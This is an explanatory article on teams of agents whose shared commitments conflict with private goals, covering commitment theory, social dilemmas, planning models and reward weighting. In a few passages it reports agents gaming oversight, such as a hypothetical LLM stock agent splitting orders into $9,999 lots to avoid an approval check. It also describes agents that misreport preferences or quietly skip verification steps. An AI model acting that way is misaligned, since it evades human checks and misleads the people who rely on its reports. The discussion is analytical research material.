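# Teams with mixed motives: team commitments and private goals in multi-agent systems

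## What is a team with mixed motives?

A team with mixed motives, or mixed-motive team, is a group of agents that have taken on tasks toward a shared goal, while each also has its own goals that can conflict with the shared one. The members may be people, ordinary programs, or agents built on language models. In most of this work, a program's "goals" are the quantities its designer has set it to maximise, such as income from its tasks. The subject is part of the study of multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs act in one environment, and it draws heavily on game theory and the philosophy of action.

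*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) gives an everyday example, in which Kate and Dan agree to cook dinner together. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they share the work on dessert. Both want the meal, but Dan would also like to watch the evening news, which he can't do while working on dessert. *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2002) gives a software example from automated systems administration. An agent has promised its team to back up a file system when another system crashes. The agent could help with the recovery, but only by breaking its promise.

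Teams with mixed motives lie between two simpler cases. In the first, all agents receive one common reward, so none has a reason to defect, though they may still find it hard to coordinate or to work out whose action earned the reward. In the second, the agents are self-interested and have no common goal; at the extreme, their rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses "mixed-motive" for everything in between, where each agent has its own reward and the rewards partly agree and partly conflict. That class is wider than mixed-motive teams. For example, two drivers who reach a junction at the same moment both want to avoid a collision and both want to go first, so their motives are mixed, but they are not a team because they have no joint project and neither has taken on a task for one.

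Research on automated bargaining uses a concept close to the narrower idea. In *From an Individual Perspective to a Team Perspective in Agent-Based Negotiation*, Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and García-Fornes describe negotiation teams whose members have their own, possibly conflicting goals but bargain as a single party because they share a goal in the negotiation. A married couple buying a house would be an example. The survey *Tasks for agent-based negotiation teams* mentions married couples, organisations and countries as parties whose members have different preferences.

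### What a team commitment is

A team commitment is a member's undertaking to do a task in the team's plan. The theories behind the term start from the single agent. The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as elements of plans, which save an agent from thinking everything through again at every moment. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this idea into a design for artificial agents. Once an agent has adopted a plan, it reasons about how to carry it out and screens out incompatible options. For example, an agent that has decided to buy a book must still choose a shop, but it need not keep reconsidering whether to buy the book.

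Bratman later built shared intention from the same material. His example in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) is two people travelling to Boston. Each intends that they travel together, and intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out taking the other by force. Each also intends their detailed plans to fit together and the two of them to respond to each other along the way. Each one's intention persists, other things equal, if and only if the other's does. All of this is largely out in the open between them. The two may have different reasons for going, so Bratman's account leaves room for private goals inside a shared activity, provided that the intentions hold.

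Philosophers disagree about whether a member who quits wrongs the others. Margaret Gilbert holds that people share an intention only when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", and in *Shared intention and personal intentions* she makes obligation one of the tests any account must pass. Bratman replies that shared activity often comes with obligations but does not require them. Members of a string quartet can play together even if they all insist that they owe each other nothing, and it is doubtful that people acquire an obligation to continue when they are jointly doing something immoral or when their partner coerced them. On either view, the designer of a team of programs must still decide what penalty, if any, should follow a broken commitment.

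Computer scientists needed something exact enough to specify a program. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, characterised commitment through its exits, that is, the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, then extended the idea to teams. Ordinary traffic, they point out, is coordinated but is not teamwork, whereas a convoy is. Suppose that A is leading B home, and each merely intends to do its part as long as the other does. If A realises that it does not know the way after all, nothing stops A from speeding off without a word. Even if that never happens, B may take an innocent turn as a sign that A has given up, and leave. The remedy is a joint commitment. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal *p*, for a reason *q*, when:

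- they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true (each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on);
- they mutually believe that both want *p* to become true;
- until they mutually believe that *p* has come true, that it never will, or that *q* no longer holds, they continue to believe that each either still wants *p*, or has privately found it achieved or impossible and wants the other to know.

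Under the last clause, a member who discovers that the goal is hopeless may stop pursuing it, but must then work to make that known. A better offer does not release a member from the commitment unless it removes the reason *q*. Levesque and colleagues call the individual version of this commitment "fanatical" and remark in a footnote that it would be better to let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with one of higher priority.

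Grosz and Kraus took a different approach in their theory of SharedPlans. A group has a collaborative plan when its members mutually believe in at least a partial recipe for the joint action and have individual or joint plans for the steps. Each member must also intend that the whole action be done and that its partners succeed in their parts. For example, Kate *intends to* make the appetizer, and she *intends that* Dan be able to make the lasagna. The second intention limits what she may do, though it does not require her to plan his cooking. Under an axiom of the theory, an agent cannot hold two intentions that it believes conflict. So if Kate knows that Dan needs the household's only lasagna pan, she cannot intend to use it for spinach squares at the same time, and she makes mushroom puffs instead.

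Sullivan, Glass and colleagues (1999), in *Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork*, observed that commitment is central to theories of collaboration, although the theories encode it differently. Commitment matters because team members divide the work, and each plans on the assumption that the others will do their parts. Kate can leave the main course out of her planning only because Dan has undertaken to make it. If every member quit at the first doubt about the others, the joint project would collapse even though all of them wanted it. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge, in *A Tuning Machine for Cooperative Problem Solving*, describe collective commitment as what takes a group from an abstract intention to action, and they give the group's attitude priority over the members' individual ones. However, they restrict their account to strictly cooperative teams, and nothing guarantees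 that priority in a mixed-motive team.

### Why commitments must sometimes give way

Making all commitments unbreakable would be simple but irrational, because agents have limited knowledge and limited time to think, and the world changes while they think. In Bratman and colleagues' account, plans must be stable in order to save reasoning, but they must also be revocable because agents make them with incomplete information. They propose a mechanism that lets certain events override the screening of options and reopen a settled plan.

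They illustrate it with a repair robot called Rosie, which sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display and finds that somebody has merely turned the contrast down. Reconsidering the plan is well worthwhile here, since turning a knob is far cheaper than fitting a new tube. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable, weighs repair against replacement at length, and settles on a repair that is too slight an improvement to justify the time spent deliberating. No setting of the mechanism avoids both kinds of mistake, because a robot that reconsiders readily wastes time and one that rarely reconsiders misses opportunities.

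Rosie's plans concern only Rosie, but the same choice has further consequences when the plan belongs to a team. Intention reconciliation means deciding which of two conflicting intentions to keep when at least one is a team commitment. Grosz and colleagues note that much earlier work on collaboration and negotiation treated team commitments as binding, so the question of which intention to keep did not arise.

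Sullivan and colleagues illustrate the difference with one choice in two settings. You have planned to upgrade an operating system this afternoon, and a friend offers you a ticket to a lecture by a Nobel Prize winner at the same time. If the computer is your own, you only need to consider your own schedule. You might do the upgrade tomorrow, unless you need the computer today to finish a tax return. If you work for a university's systems administration group and the upgrade is your part of its work, you must also consider how your colleagues will react, whether they will rely on you again, and how much the missed upgrade would harm the group. The ticket is an outside offer, an opportunity that a member can take only by dropping a team task. The group cost is the loss to the whole team when that task is dropped.

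### The social dilemma inside a team

One administrator at a lecture does little harm. If every administrator goes, the group suffers badly, even though each may have been right to go, judging only by their own payoff. In an invented example, two members each have a team task worth 10 to whoever does it, and each receives an outside offer worth 14. Taking the offer means dropping the task, which loses the team 6, split equally between the two members. Each cell of the table gives the first member's payoff and then the second's.

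| | Second member keeps its task | Second member drops its task |
|---|---|---|
| **First member keeps its task** | 10, 10 | 7, 11 |
| **First member drops its task** | 11, 7 | 8, 8 |

The first member earns more by dropping its task, whatever the second does. It earns 11 instead of 10 if the second keeps its task, and 8 instead of 7 if the second drops it. The second member is in the same position, so both drop their tasks and earn 8 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping them. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Both keeping their tasks is not an equilibrium, because either member could then raise its earnings from 10 to 11 by dropping its task. A social dilemma is a situation in which each member gains by defecting, here by dropping its task, yet all are worse off if all defect than if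 none do. This two-player case is called the prisoner's dilemma.

The table also shows free-riding, which means gaining from others' contributions while contributing less oneself. A member who leaves while its partner stays earns 11, but would earn only 8 if both left. The difference of 3 is its share of a second group cost, which it avoids because its partner stayed. Sullivan and colleagues warn that policies that encourage members to turn down tempting offers for the good of the group can be exploited in this way.

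The same arithmetic applies to larger teams. Let *g* be what a member gains by taking the outside offer instead of doing its task, let *c* be the group's loss from one dropped task, and let *n* members share that loss equally. A member gains by leaving whenever *g* is greater than *c/n*, but this lowers the group's total only when *g* is less than *c*. The dilemma therefore arises when *g* is between *c/n* and *c*. In the example, *g* is 4, *c/n* is 3 and *c* is 6. With ten members, *c/n* would fall to 0.6, so a member would gain by leaving even if *g* were much smaller.

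Above the upper limit, where *g* exceeds *c*, dropping the task raises the total, and every member could be better off if the team shared the gains. The crash recovery may well be such a case, since a late backup does less harm than a dead server that can stop everyone's work. A rule that forbade all departures would therefore lose some of the value a team could have.

Grosz and colleagues compare keeping or dropping a team task with cooperating or defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but a single round of that game leaves out much of what they study. Their agents meet week after week, and the tasks and offers change each time, partly because of what the agents did before. A member that expects to work with the same partners again has to consider its future income. Grosz and colleagues use their simulation system, SPIRE, to test norms that use this incentive by rewarding reliable members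 and penalising the others.

### Three ways to fail the team

The payoff table assumes open decommitment, in which a member drops a task it had committed to and the whole team knows. For example, the administrator agent announces that it is leaving the backup to deal with the crash. The team can then look for a replacement, charge a penalty, or decide that the agent was right to leave.

A member can also keep its task but put less effort into it. For example, the agent runs the backup on time but skips the slow check that the files can be restored. Nobody notices until somebody needs a file, and even then a faulty disk could be the cause. Economists call conduct that others cannot observe "hidden action". A penalty for dropping tasks does not deter it, because the record shows no dropped task.

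An agent that misreports its preferences can harm the team before any work begins. When the team allocates tasks, the agent overstates how much it wants to avoid night work, and the backups go to another team member. Even if it then completes every task it accepted with full effort, it may have shifted the burden onto its partners. The agent's preferences are private, so a perfect log of its actions would not by itself expose the lie.

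Joint-commitment theory offers limited help against either kind of concealment. It requires members to tell each other when a goal is finished or hopeless, and it specifies what a committed member believes and wants, but others can judge this only from the member's words and actions. Levesque and colleagues conceded that their account provides no criteria for avoiding deception or recognising true commitment. On their definition, a member who is merely suspicious of its partner's goals is also no longer jointly committed, even if the partner is sincere and believes that they both are.

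## Why has multi-agent research paid such teams little attention?

The claim that researchers neglected mixed-motive teams comes from *Tasks for agent-based negotiation teams*, a survey of automated bargaining. In discussing how a team should allocate roles, Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues observe that members may have goals of their own and add that teams with mixed motives "have not been extensively studied in multi-agent literature". They name two exceptions: the work of Grosz and colleagues on norms and broken commitments, and a planning model with individual as well as team rewards, which Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2007) described in *Between collaboration and competition*, a paper for a 2003 workshop. Paruchuri and colleagues had already made the same complaint, finding "almost no work" on teams of self-interested agents, although they considered such teams common.

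Neither statement rests on a count of papers, and people who introduce a new model have some reason to describe the field as empty. The survey also names only two exceptions, which is too few. Grosz and colleagues list several closely related studies in their review of earlier work. Hogg and Jennings, for instance, built agents that weigh their own utility against that of their teammates, and Teague and Sonenberg compared ways to discourage agents from dropping collaborative tasks when something better turns up. Most of the other studies they list do not quite deal with mixed-motive teams. Sen, like Xuan and Lesser, studied pairs of agents, while Kalenka and Jennings asked whether agents loading a warehouse would help each other but did not let them drop a commitment. Still, this is a handful of papers, and Sarit Kraus co-wrote both of the survey's exceptions, so the complaint was broadly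 right for its time.

### Binding commitments and a single reward

Theories of teamwork mostly treated commitments as binding. Sullivan and colleagues attribute this to a division between two lines of research. Researchers studying collaboration focused on commitment to the joint activity, while those studying how agents revise their plans worked mainly on single agents. As a result, neither group paid much attention to when a member may revise its part of a team's plan.

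Methods for forming teams also made little allowance for private goals within a team. In a framework by Dignum and colleagues, which Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues review, one agent drafts an abstract plan, looks for others with the right abilities and persuades them to join. In most such frameworks, agents cooperate fully once they have committed to the joint goal, so their private preferences matter only until they agree. This explains why few people studied decommitment, but not why hidden action was neglected, since in hidden action nobody drops a task.

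Planning models excluded private goals by definition. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, define a team as agents that work selflessly towards a common goal, with "no other private goals of their own". Team members may see different parts of the world and may incur a penalty for sending messages, but they share a single reward function, which assigns one number to each combination of world state and joint action.

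Researchers had good reasons to assume a common reward. Even with one, finding the best policy for a team that cannot communicate is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No efficient general method for it can exist. With free communication the problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists still believe to be intractable. A common reward also makes "best" well defined, so Pynadath and Tambe could measure how far existing teamwork strategies fell short of the best policy. When members want different things, the designer must first decide what counts as a good result. Du and colleagues give two candidates, the sum of all rewards and the reward of the worst-off agent, and a policy that maximizes one may not maximize the other.

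Milind Tambe co-wrote this definition of a selfless team and, about a year later, a complaint that hardly anyone studied selfish ones. So at least some of the people who used a single reward knew that it left out selfish teams. Later work on planning relaxed this assumption. *Integrated Cooperation and Competition in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, by Wray, Kumar and Zilberstein, starts from the observation that many real problems are neither purely cooperative nor purely competitive.

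### Self-interested players without a team plan

In *Conflicts in teamwork*, Tambe and colleagues count at least four competing approaches to building multi-agent systems. One works with beliefs, desires and intentions, one with constraints that agents try to satisfy jointly, one with planning under uncertainty, and one with auctions and game theory. A theory of mixed-motive teams needs to cover both commitment and self-interest, but commitment was mainly a topic for the first approach and self-interest for the last.

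Game theorists have studied groups in their research on coalition formation, which covers how to work out what each possible group of agents would be worth, how to divide the agents into groups, and how to share out what a group earns. One branch deals with buyers who pool their orders to get a volume discount. A coalition is stable if no buyer would gain by leaving it for another, so the analysis centres on the temptation to leave. But the buyers have little to do for one another after they join, and nobody's work depends on a task that somebody else has promised to finish. Many of these methods also assume a payoff that members can split, and Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues point out that friends who book a holiday together can split its price but not the location of the hotel.

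Contract research came closer, since Sandholm and Lesser let an agent leave a contract by paying a fee fixed in advance. However, Grosz and colleagues note that the contracts in this line of work join two or three agents, and that in three-agent contracts one agent hires the other two, who do not work as a team. Economists and game theorists thus wrote much more about leaving a group or a deal than about leaving a task in a shared plan.

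### One owner for all the agents

Who owned the agents probably mattered too. A designer who builds every agent in a system can give them all the team's goal, and will tend to see a private goal as a fault to remove. The two exceptions fit this explanation, since both had reason to think about separate interests. Grosz and colleagues considered agents built by separate designers, each of whom might be tempted to make an agent slightly less responsible than the rest. Paruchuri and colleagues worked with Electric Elves, a system of personal assistant agents.

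Yet agents with the same owner can still have conflicting motives. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider organisations that control all of their own agents, which are built on large language models (LLMs). They describe a retailer with a stock agent that must keep products available and a cash agent that must keep money from being tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months of reserves, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks everything "critical". The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its purchases into lots of $9,999. Both agents meet their own targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and alternates between shortages and surpluses.

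The case is hypothetical, but it requires only two departments with separate targets. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents under one owner may free-ride on one another. Researchers may have set the problem aside because the agents share an owner, but that was never a good reason to ignore it.

### A game that changes as agents play it

Grosz and colleagues emphasised that such teams are hard to analyse mathematically. In SPIRE, their simulation system, an agent that drops a task this week may receive worse tasks in later weeks, so researchers cannot analyse each week as a separate game. The agents may also differ from one another, which makes it hard to simplify the analysis by treating the group as a single agent. Goldman and Kraus had built formal models of a similar situation with two sellers and three buyers, but larger numbers proved difficult to model. The standard mathematics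 for decisions that unfold over time, the Markov decision process, was not yet developed enough to handle agents that both collaborate and pursue their own interests, so simulation was the practical alternative.

Some of the difficulty lay in SPIRE's details, however. Das, Grosz and Pfeffer (2002), in *Learning and Decision-Making for Intention Reconciliation*, cut the model down to seven parameters and derived an exact rule for when a member leaves. In their version, a task with market value *M* pays the member

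*M* + *αG* + *βI*,

where *G* is the group's reputation, *I* is the member's own reputation (between −1 and 0), and *α* and *β* set how much each one counts. After every round the member's reputation becomes *γI* if it kept its task and *γI* − (1 − *γ*) if it dropped it. The constant *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the group forgets.

Dropping a task therefore lowers the member's reputation in the next round by 1 − *γ*, and its expected pay by *β*(1 − *γ*), whatever its reputation was before. The member multiplies this loss by *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which is the sum of *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ and so on, where *δ* is the weight it gives to the future. If the outside offer is worth *O* and the task is worth *T* to the member, it leaves when

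*O* − *T* > *β*(1 − *γ*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Suppose *β* is 4 and *γ* is 0.5. A member with *δ* = 0.5 leaves for any offer that beats its task by more than 2, whereas one with *δ* = 0.8 leaves only if the offer beats its task by more than 8. Neither has to know its own reputation or anyone else's. The rule does not include *α*. The member counts the damage to its own reputation but ignores the damage to the group's, even though damage to the group's reputation lowers everybody's pay.

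The rule treats the next round's loss as if it recurred forever, although the group gradually forgives, and it ignores future outside offers. It also describes only how a member with a given *δ* behaves, so Das and colleagues went back to simulation to find which cutoff serves a whole group best. When several members learn at the same time, each one's environment changes as the others do, and standard learning algorithms are not guaranteed to converge. Hard mathematics was therefore a real obstacle, but researchers could get past part of it by simplifying as early as 2002.

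### Social dilemmas are not always teams

There is now a great deal of "mixed-motive" research, much of it on agents that learn by trial and error in social dilemmas. Du and colleagues use football to distinguish mixed motives from social dilemmas. Players who want their team to win and also want to score personally have mixed motives, but the two aims mostly agree because goals help the team. If each player instead did best by scoring an own goal before anyone else, private and team interests would conflict, and the game would be a social dilemma.

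A football side is a team in the full sense, with a shared aim and a division of work. In most social dilemmas in this literature, players draw on a common resource or contribute to a common pot, but none has taken on a particular job. A player who contributes nothing is free-riding but breaks no commitment, because nobody has planned around its contribution and it has no task that a replacement could take over. Findings about free-riding in these settings may well apply to mixed-motive teams, but they are much less useful for deciding when a team should release a member from a task.

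When researchers add teams to these games, they usually define a team as a set of agents that share rewards. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022), teammates have a common interest, and mixed motives arise only between agents on different teams. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) notes that earlier work on cooperation in mixed-motive settings typically assumed that a fully cooperative population does best.

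*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) challenges that assumption. An agent's "credo" regulates how far it pursues its own reward, its team's and that of the whole population. In the experiments, a population could earn over 30 per cent more when its agents partly pursued personal or narrower group goals than when they all pursued the common one. This work puts private goals inside a team and suggests that some of them are useful, but a credo records only what an agent values and not what it has promised to do.

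### Agents with different owners

Like the older work, much research on teams of language-model agents builds cooperation into the set-up. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that tells the agents they are a team of expert researchers collaborating on a report. In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025), a planner, a writer, a coder and others pursue a shared objective, and only their notes, to-do lists and working guesses are private. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares members to networked computers that work independently, exchange messages, run at the same time and sometimes fail. This comparison covers members that make mistakes but not members that would prefer to pursue other goals.

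Teams of agents can neglect a shared goal even when their members have no private goals. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports tests in which a safety goal and a business goal could not both be met. Teams did worse on safety than a single agent in most of the tests, and the difference did not appear to shrink with more capable models. A substantial part of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which no member treats the shared goal as its own job. A team's neglect of its shared goal is therefore weak evidence that its members had private goals.

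Assuming a common goal is harder to defend when agents answer to different people. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) points out that two widely used standards, one for connecting agents to tools and one for delegating work between agents, both assume that a single person or organisation is in charge. In its example, Alice and Bob are engineers on the same software team. Alice's agent sets out to fix a security bug in the login code while Bob's sets out to tidy the same files, and neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. Agents with different owners may also have incentives to misreport what they know.

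MPAC is a protocol for such cases. Agents announce what they intend to do before doing it, the system flags overlaps, and a person can settle disputes. In a code-review test with three agents, MPAC cut the time spent on coordination from about 69 seconds to 3. The agents spent less time waiting, but the result doesn't show whether an agent would put its owner's interests ahead of the team's.

Other work on agents with separate owners takes up loyalty and promises, mostly outside teams. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) deals with agents that companies already offer for jobs such as disputing a phone bill, and argues that researchers have under-studied how an agent stays loyal to its owner while talking to somebody else. That other party is usually a counterparty, not a teammate. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) have two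 agents trade coloured chips to cross a board, in a game descended from Colored Trails (Grosz and others, 2004). In one version the agents promise to pay for each other's later moves and can later break the promise, but each tries only to raise its own score. Wyse and colleagues say that contracts which language-model agents negotiate and carry out themselves are largely unexplored.

In their survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) still describe the field as young, writing that recent work "has begun to explore" mixed-motive systems of language models. Their examples are variants of the board game Diplomacy and the prisoner's dilemma, an auction in which models bid over generated text, and, closest to a team, a public-goods game with rewards tuned to make cooperation stable.

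Some of the missing work on teams proper appeared in 2026, so low effort and unreliable teammates are no longer neglected subjects. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests whether members put in effort when they bear the whole burden of it but receive only a share of the team's output. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines agents that are told to cooperate but gain nothing by helping, and *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) studies how teams detect and correct misaligned members.

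Decommitment has received less attention. In MPAC, Alice's agent can withdraw a bug fix it has announced, perhaps because Alice has more urgent work, and another agent can claim an announced task if its owner becomes unavailable. Grosz and colleagues asked in 2002 what a member should lose by such a withdrawal over months of working with the same partners. Nobody seems to have tested this yet with a lasting team of language-model agents that receive better offers after accepting their tasks.

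## How can a team goal and private goals be put into one model?

Researchers who plan for several agents under uncertainty mostly use one of two models. In a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, the world is in one of several states, and at each step every agent chooses an action. The actions together determine how likely each next state is. No agent sees the state directly. Each gets its own observation, which may be incomplete or wrong. All agents receive the same reward. A joint policy gives each agent a rule for choosing actions from its observations so far, and the best joint policy has the highest expected total reward. Oliehoek and Visser, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Collaboration*, illustrate models of cooperation with crisis management, where crews may see different parts of a city but all want to limit the damage.

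A partially observable stochastic game has the same states, actions and observations, but each agent has its own reward. Usually no joint policy is then best for everyone, so researchers look for a Nash equilibrium. A designer could add the team's success to each agent's reward, but would have to decide how much it should count. Neither model has a separate place for a goal that belongs to the team.

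### Electric Elves

Paruchuri and colleagues' model includes both individual and team rewards and is based on partially observable decision processes. They applied it to the Electric Elves assistants at the University of Southern California. According to Tambe and colleagues, 15 to 20 of these agents ran continuously for nine months, rescheduling meetings, choosing presenters for research meetings, keeping track of people and ordering meals.

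Each assistant worked for one person, so it had to look after that person's interests as well as the group's. A research group needs somebody to present, for example, but each member may hope somebody else will do it. Timing could also cause conflict, because an assistant that was unsure what its user wanted could ask, but the rest of the team might have to wait for the answer. The assistants therefore planned ahead. An assistant might ask its user, push back the deadline at some inconvenience, and make the decision itself if no answer came. It chose among such plans by weighing the quality of the decision against the disruption to the user and the delay to the team.

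Paruchuri and colleagues used the system to show how competition can arise in a collaborative setting and why earlier methods handled it badly. They offered only initial thoughts on a remedy and observed that game theory and decision theory had not yet produced a clear-cut solution for systems of agents.

### A limit on what the group can lose

Wray and colleagues' cooperative-competitive process gives the team goal a separate reward. It has the states, actions and observations of a Dec-POMDP, but with a group reward *R*₀ and a private reward *R*ᵢ for each member *i*. Each joint policy therefore has a group value *V*₀ and a private value *V*ᵢ for each member, which are the expected totals of the corresponding rewards, with later rewards possibly discounted. The group reward need not be the sum of the private rewards, so a team can have a goal that no member's reward reflects.

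The model balances the two through slack, the amount of group value that members may give up in pursuit of their private goals. In the group-dominant version, the team's goal comes first:

1. Find *V*₀\*, the highest group value that any joint policy can reach.
2. Keep only the joint policies whose group value is at least *V*₀\* − *δ*, where *δ* is the slack.
3. Among these, choose one in which no member can raise its own private value by changing its policy, unless the change would take the group below that floor.

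The individual-dominant version puts private goals first. It starts from the Nash equilibria of the private rewards, with no minimum group value. It keeps only the equilibria in which every member *i* gets within its own slack *δ*ᵢ of *V*ᵢ\*, the highest value the member could get under any joint policy. It then picks the one with the highest group value.

Both older models are special cases. If every reward is the same and the slack is zero, the group-dominant version is a Dec-POMDP. If the slack is so large that it rules nothing out, the group reward has no effect and the result is a stochastic game.

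Suppose that two members each choose A or B once, without randomising, and that the values are as follows.

| First member, second member | Group value | First member's private payoff | Second member's private payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| A, B | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| B, B | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Privately, each member does better by 1 with B, whatever the other does. In the group-dominant version, the outcome depends on the slack:

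- **Slack 0.** Only AA reaches the full group value of 10, so the result is AA.
- **Slack 1.** AB and BA are now allowed. AA is no longer stable, because either member can move from 3 to 4 by switching to B. Once one has switched, the other would like to follow and get 1 instead of 0, but BB would cost the group 4. The result is AB or BA.
- **Slack 4.** BB is now allowed as well, so the second member follows the first and the result is BB.

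More freedom to pursue private goals has left each member with 1 instead of 3. Slack limits what members can take from the group but not what they can take from each other. With a slack of 1, whoever switches first uses up the whole allowance, gets 4 and leaves its partner with nothing.

The individual-dominant version does no better here. BB is the only equilibrium of the private payoffs, and the most a member could get is 4, so BB passes the test and is the solution if each member's slack is at least 3. Otherwise there is no solution. This version is more useful when the private rewards have several equilibria and the group reward can be used to choose between them.

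The model also assumes that members will respect the floor on group value, but it gives them no reason to do so. At AA, either member would still gain by switching to B. When the slack is zero, the model rules out that switch, but a real team would need some way to prevent it.

### Computing a policy and testing it on robots

No algorithm can solve every cooperative-competitive process that runs without a time limit. Wray and colleagues therefore gave each member a small controller with a fixed number of nodes, which serve as a limited memory. At each node, the member picks an action according to set probabilities and then moves to another node depending on what it observes.

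Their algorithm for the group-dominant version first searches for the controllers that earn the most group reward, and uses their value as the benchmark. It then picks one member, holds the others' controllers fixed, and searches for the controller that earns this member the most private reward while keeping the group's value within *δ* of the benchmark. It repeats this for each member in turn until the members' private values settle.

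Wray and colleagues proved that the procedure settles, and that the result stays within the slack, if each member has a finite number of policies and the private rewards form a potential game. In a potential game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, a single function goes up whenever a member improves its own value, so the members can't undo one another's changes forever.

The guarantee is relative to the benchmark, which may be lower than the best possible group value. If the best possible value is 10 but the solver finds only 9, a slack of 1 allows the group value to fall to 8. The published pseudocode also replaces the benchmark with the latest group value after each member's turn. If followed literally, it would let the group value fall by up to *δ* at each turn, so a program should keep the original benchmark.

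Wray and colleagues tested the algorithm on two agents in a grid of four squares, each with a box to push. The group reward was 2 minus the distance between the agents, so it was highest when they met. In the first task, Prisoner Meeting, the private rewards followed the prisoner's dilemma. An agent got 3 if it alone pushed its box, 2 if neither pushed, 1 if both did and 0 if only the other did. In the second task, Battle Meeting, pushing a box earned a reward only if the agents were close together, and the agent whose box was pushed got twice as much as the other.

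The researchers raised the slack from 0 to 25 and ran 1,000 trials at each setting, in tasks where the group could earn at most 40. Group value fell as slack rose in both tasks. Private values rose in Battle Meeting but fell in Prisoner Meeting, as they do in the worked example. One agent always ended up ahead of the other, although they started from identical positions. A main reason was the order in which the algorithm processed them. Wray and colleagues suggest that a fairer method could reserve part of the slack for each member, but expect it to need more rounds of computation.

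Two real robots, Alice and Bob, also ran the policies. In Prisoner Meeting with no slack, Bob went to meet Alice and neither pushed a box. With a slack of 25, each pushed its own box instead of meeting the other. In Battle Meeting with the same slack, Bob pushed its box and Alice joined Bob for the smaller reward.

The policies worked on physical robots, but the problems were tiny and still slow to solve. In Battle Meeting, the average computing time rose from about seven minutes with two nodes per controller to three hours with six. The method also needs a central planner with access to every member's private reward.

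### Weighting the rewards

A simpler approach is to add the rewards together. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) describes training agents on a mixture of selfish and social rewards as the simplest way to balance the two. Hao and colleagues use the same form for language-model agents. If *w* is the weight that a member gives to the team, it maximises

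(1 − *w*) × private reward + *w* × team reward.

In the worked example, a member whose partner chooses A gains 1 privately by switching from A to B but lowers the group's payoff by 1, so it stays with A only if *w* is above 1/2. If its partner chooses B, the same switch still gains it 1 but lowers the group's payoff by 3, so it stays with A only if *w* is above 1/4. The result is AA when both members' weights are above 1/2, AB or BA when both are between 1/4 and 1/2, and BB when both are below 1/4.

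These are the same three outcomes as with slack, but the two methods can differ in other cases. A weight sets a rate of exchange between team and private gains, so unless *w* is 1, a large enough private gain can justify any loss to the team. Slack sets a fixed limit on the team's loss, but a member may cause the full permitted loss for a trivial private gain.

Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general condition. Suppose that all members are doing what is best for the team, and that one could gain *p* privately by doing something else, which would cost the team *q*. The team's best outcome is an equilibrium if every member's weight satisfies

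*w* > *p*/(*p* + *q*)

for each such alternative. Members therefore need not be completely loyal, although the condition does not exclude other, worse equilibria.

Their experiments went beyond this theory. In one, four predators had to surround a prey on a 10-by-10 grid. Each predator had a preferred way of hunting, which the researchers turned into a private reward. They then used 34 training runs to search for good weights. In the best team, the four predators gave the shared reward a weight of only 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35. That team caught the prey in about 18 steps on average, less than half the time the strongest baseline took.

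In the other experiment, four agents each played one note at a time and had to produce a varied sequence of valid chords. Only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations of notes were valid. The best weights on the shared reward were 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49. With these weights, the agents did more than three times better than completely selfless agents.

The private goals in these experiments were preferences about how to do the shared task, which is a milder conflict than an outside offer. Three of the four hunting styles could already catch the prey, so a predator's own preference gave it useful guidance during the hunt, while the shared reward arrived only at the end. This guidance can't fully explain why private preferences helped, because giving them some weight helped even when the preference was to move at random, although those teams did worse overall. Durugkar and colleagues acknowledged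 the gap between these results and their theory, in which private preferences can at best do no harm.

### Why complete loyalty did not always do best

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht expressed an agent's credo as weights on its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole population's average reward, with the three weights adding up to 1.

Their main test was a game called Cleanup. Six agents, in three teams of two, share a river and an orchard. Apples grow only if agents keep the river clean, but an agent earns a reward of 1 for picking an apple and nothing for cleaning, so each has an incentive to leave the cleaning to others. The researchers tried 21 credos, giving all six agents the same one each time, and repeated each experiment eight times.

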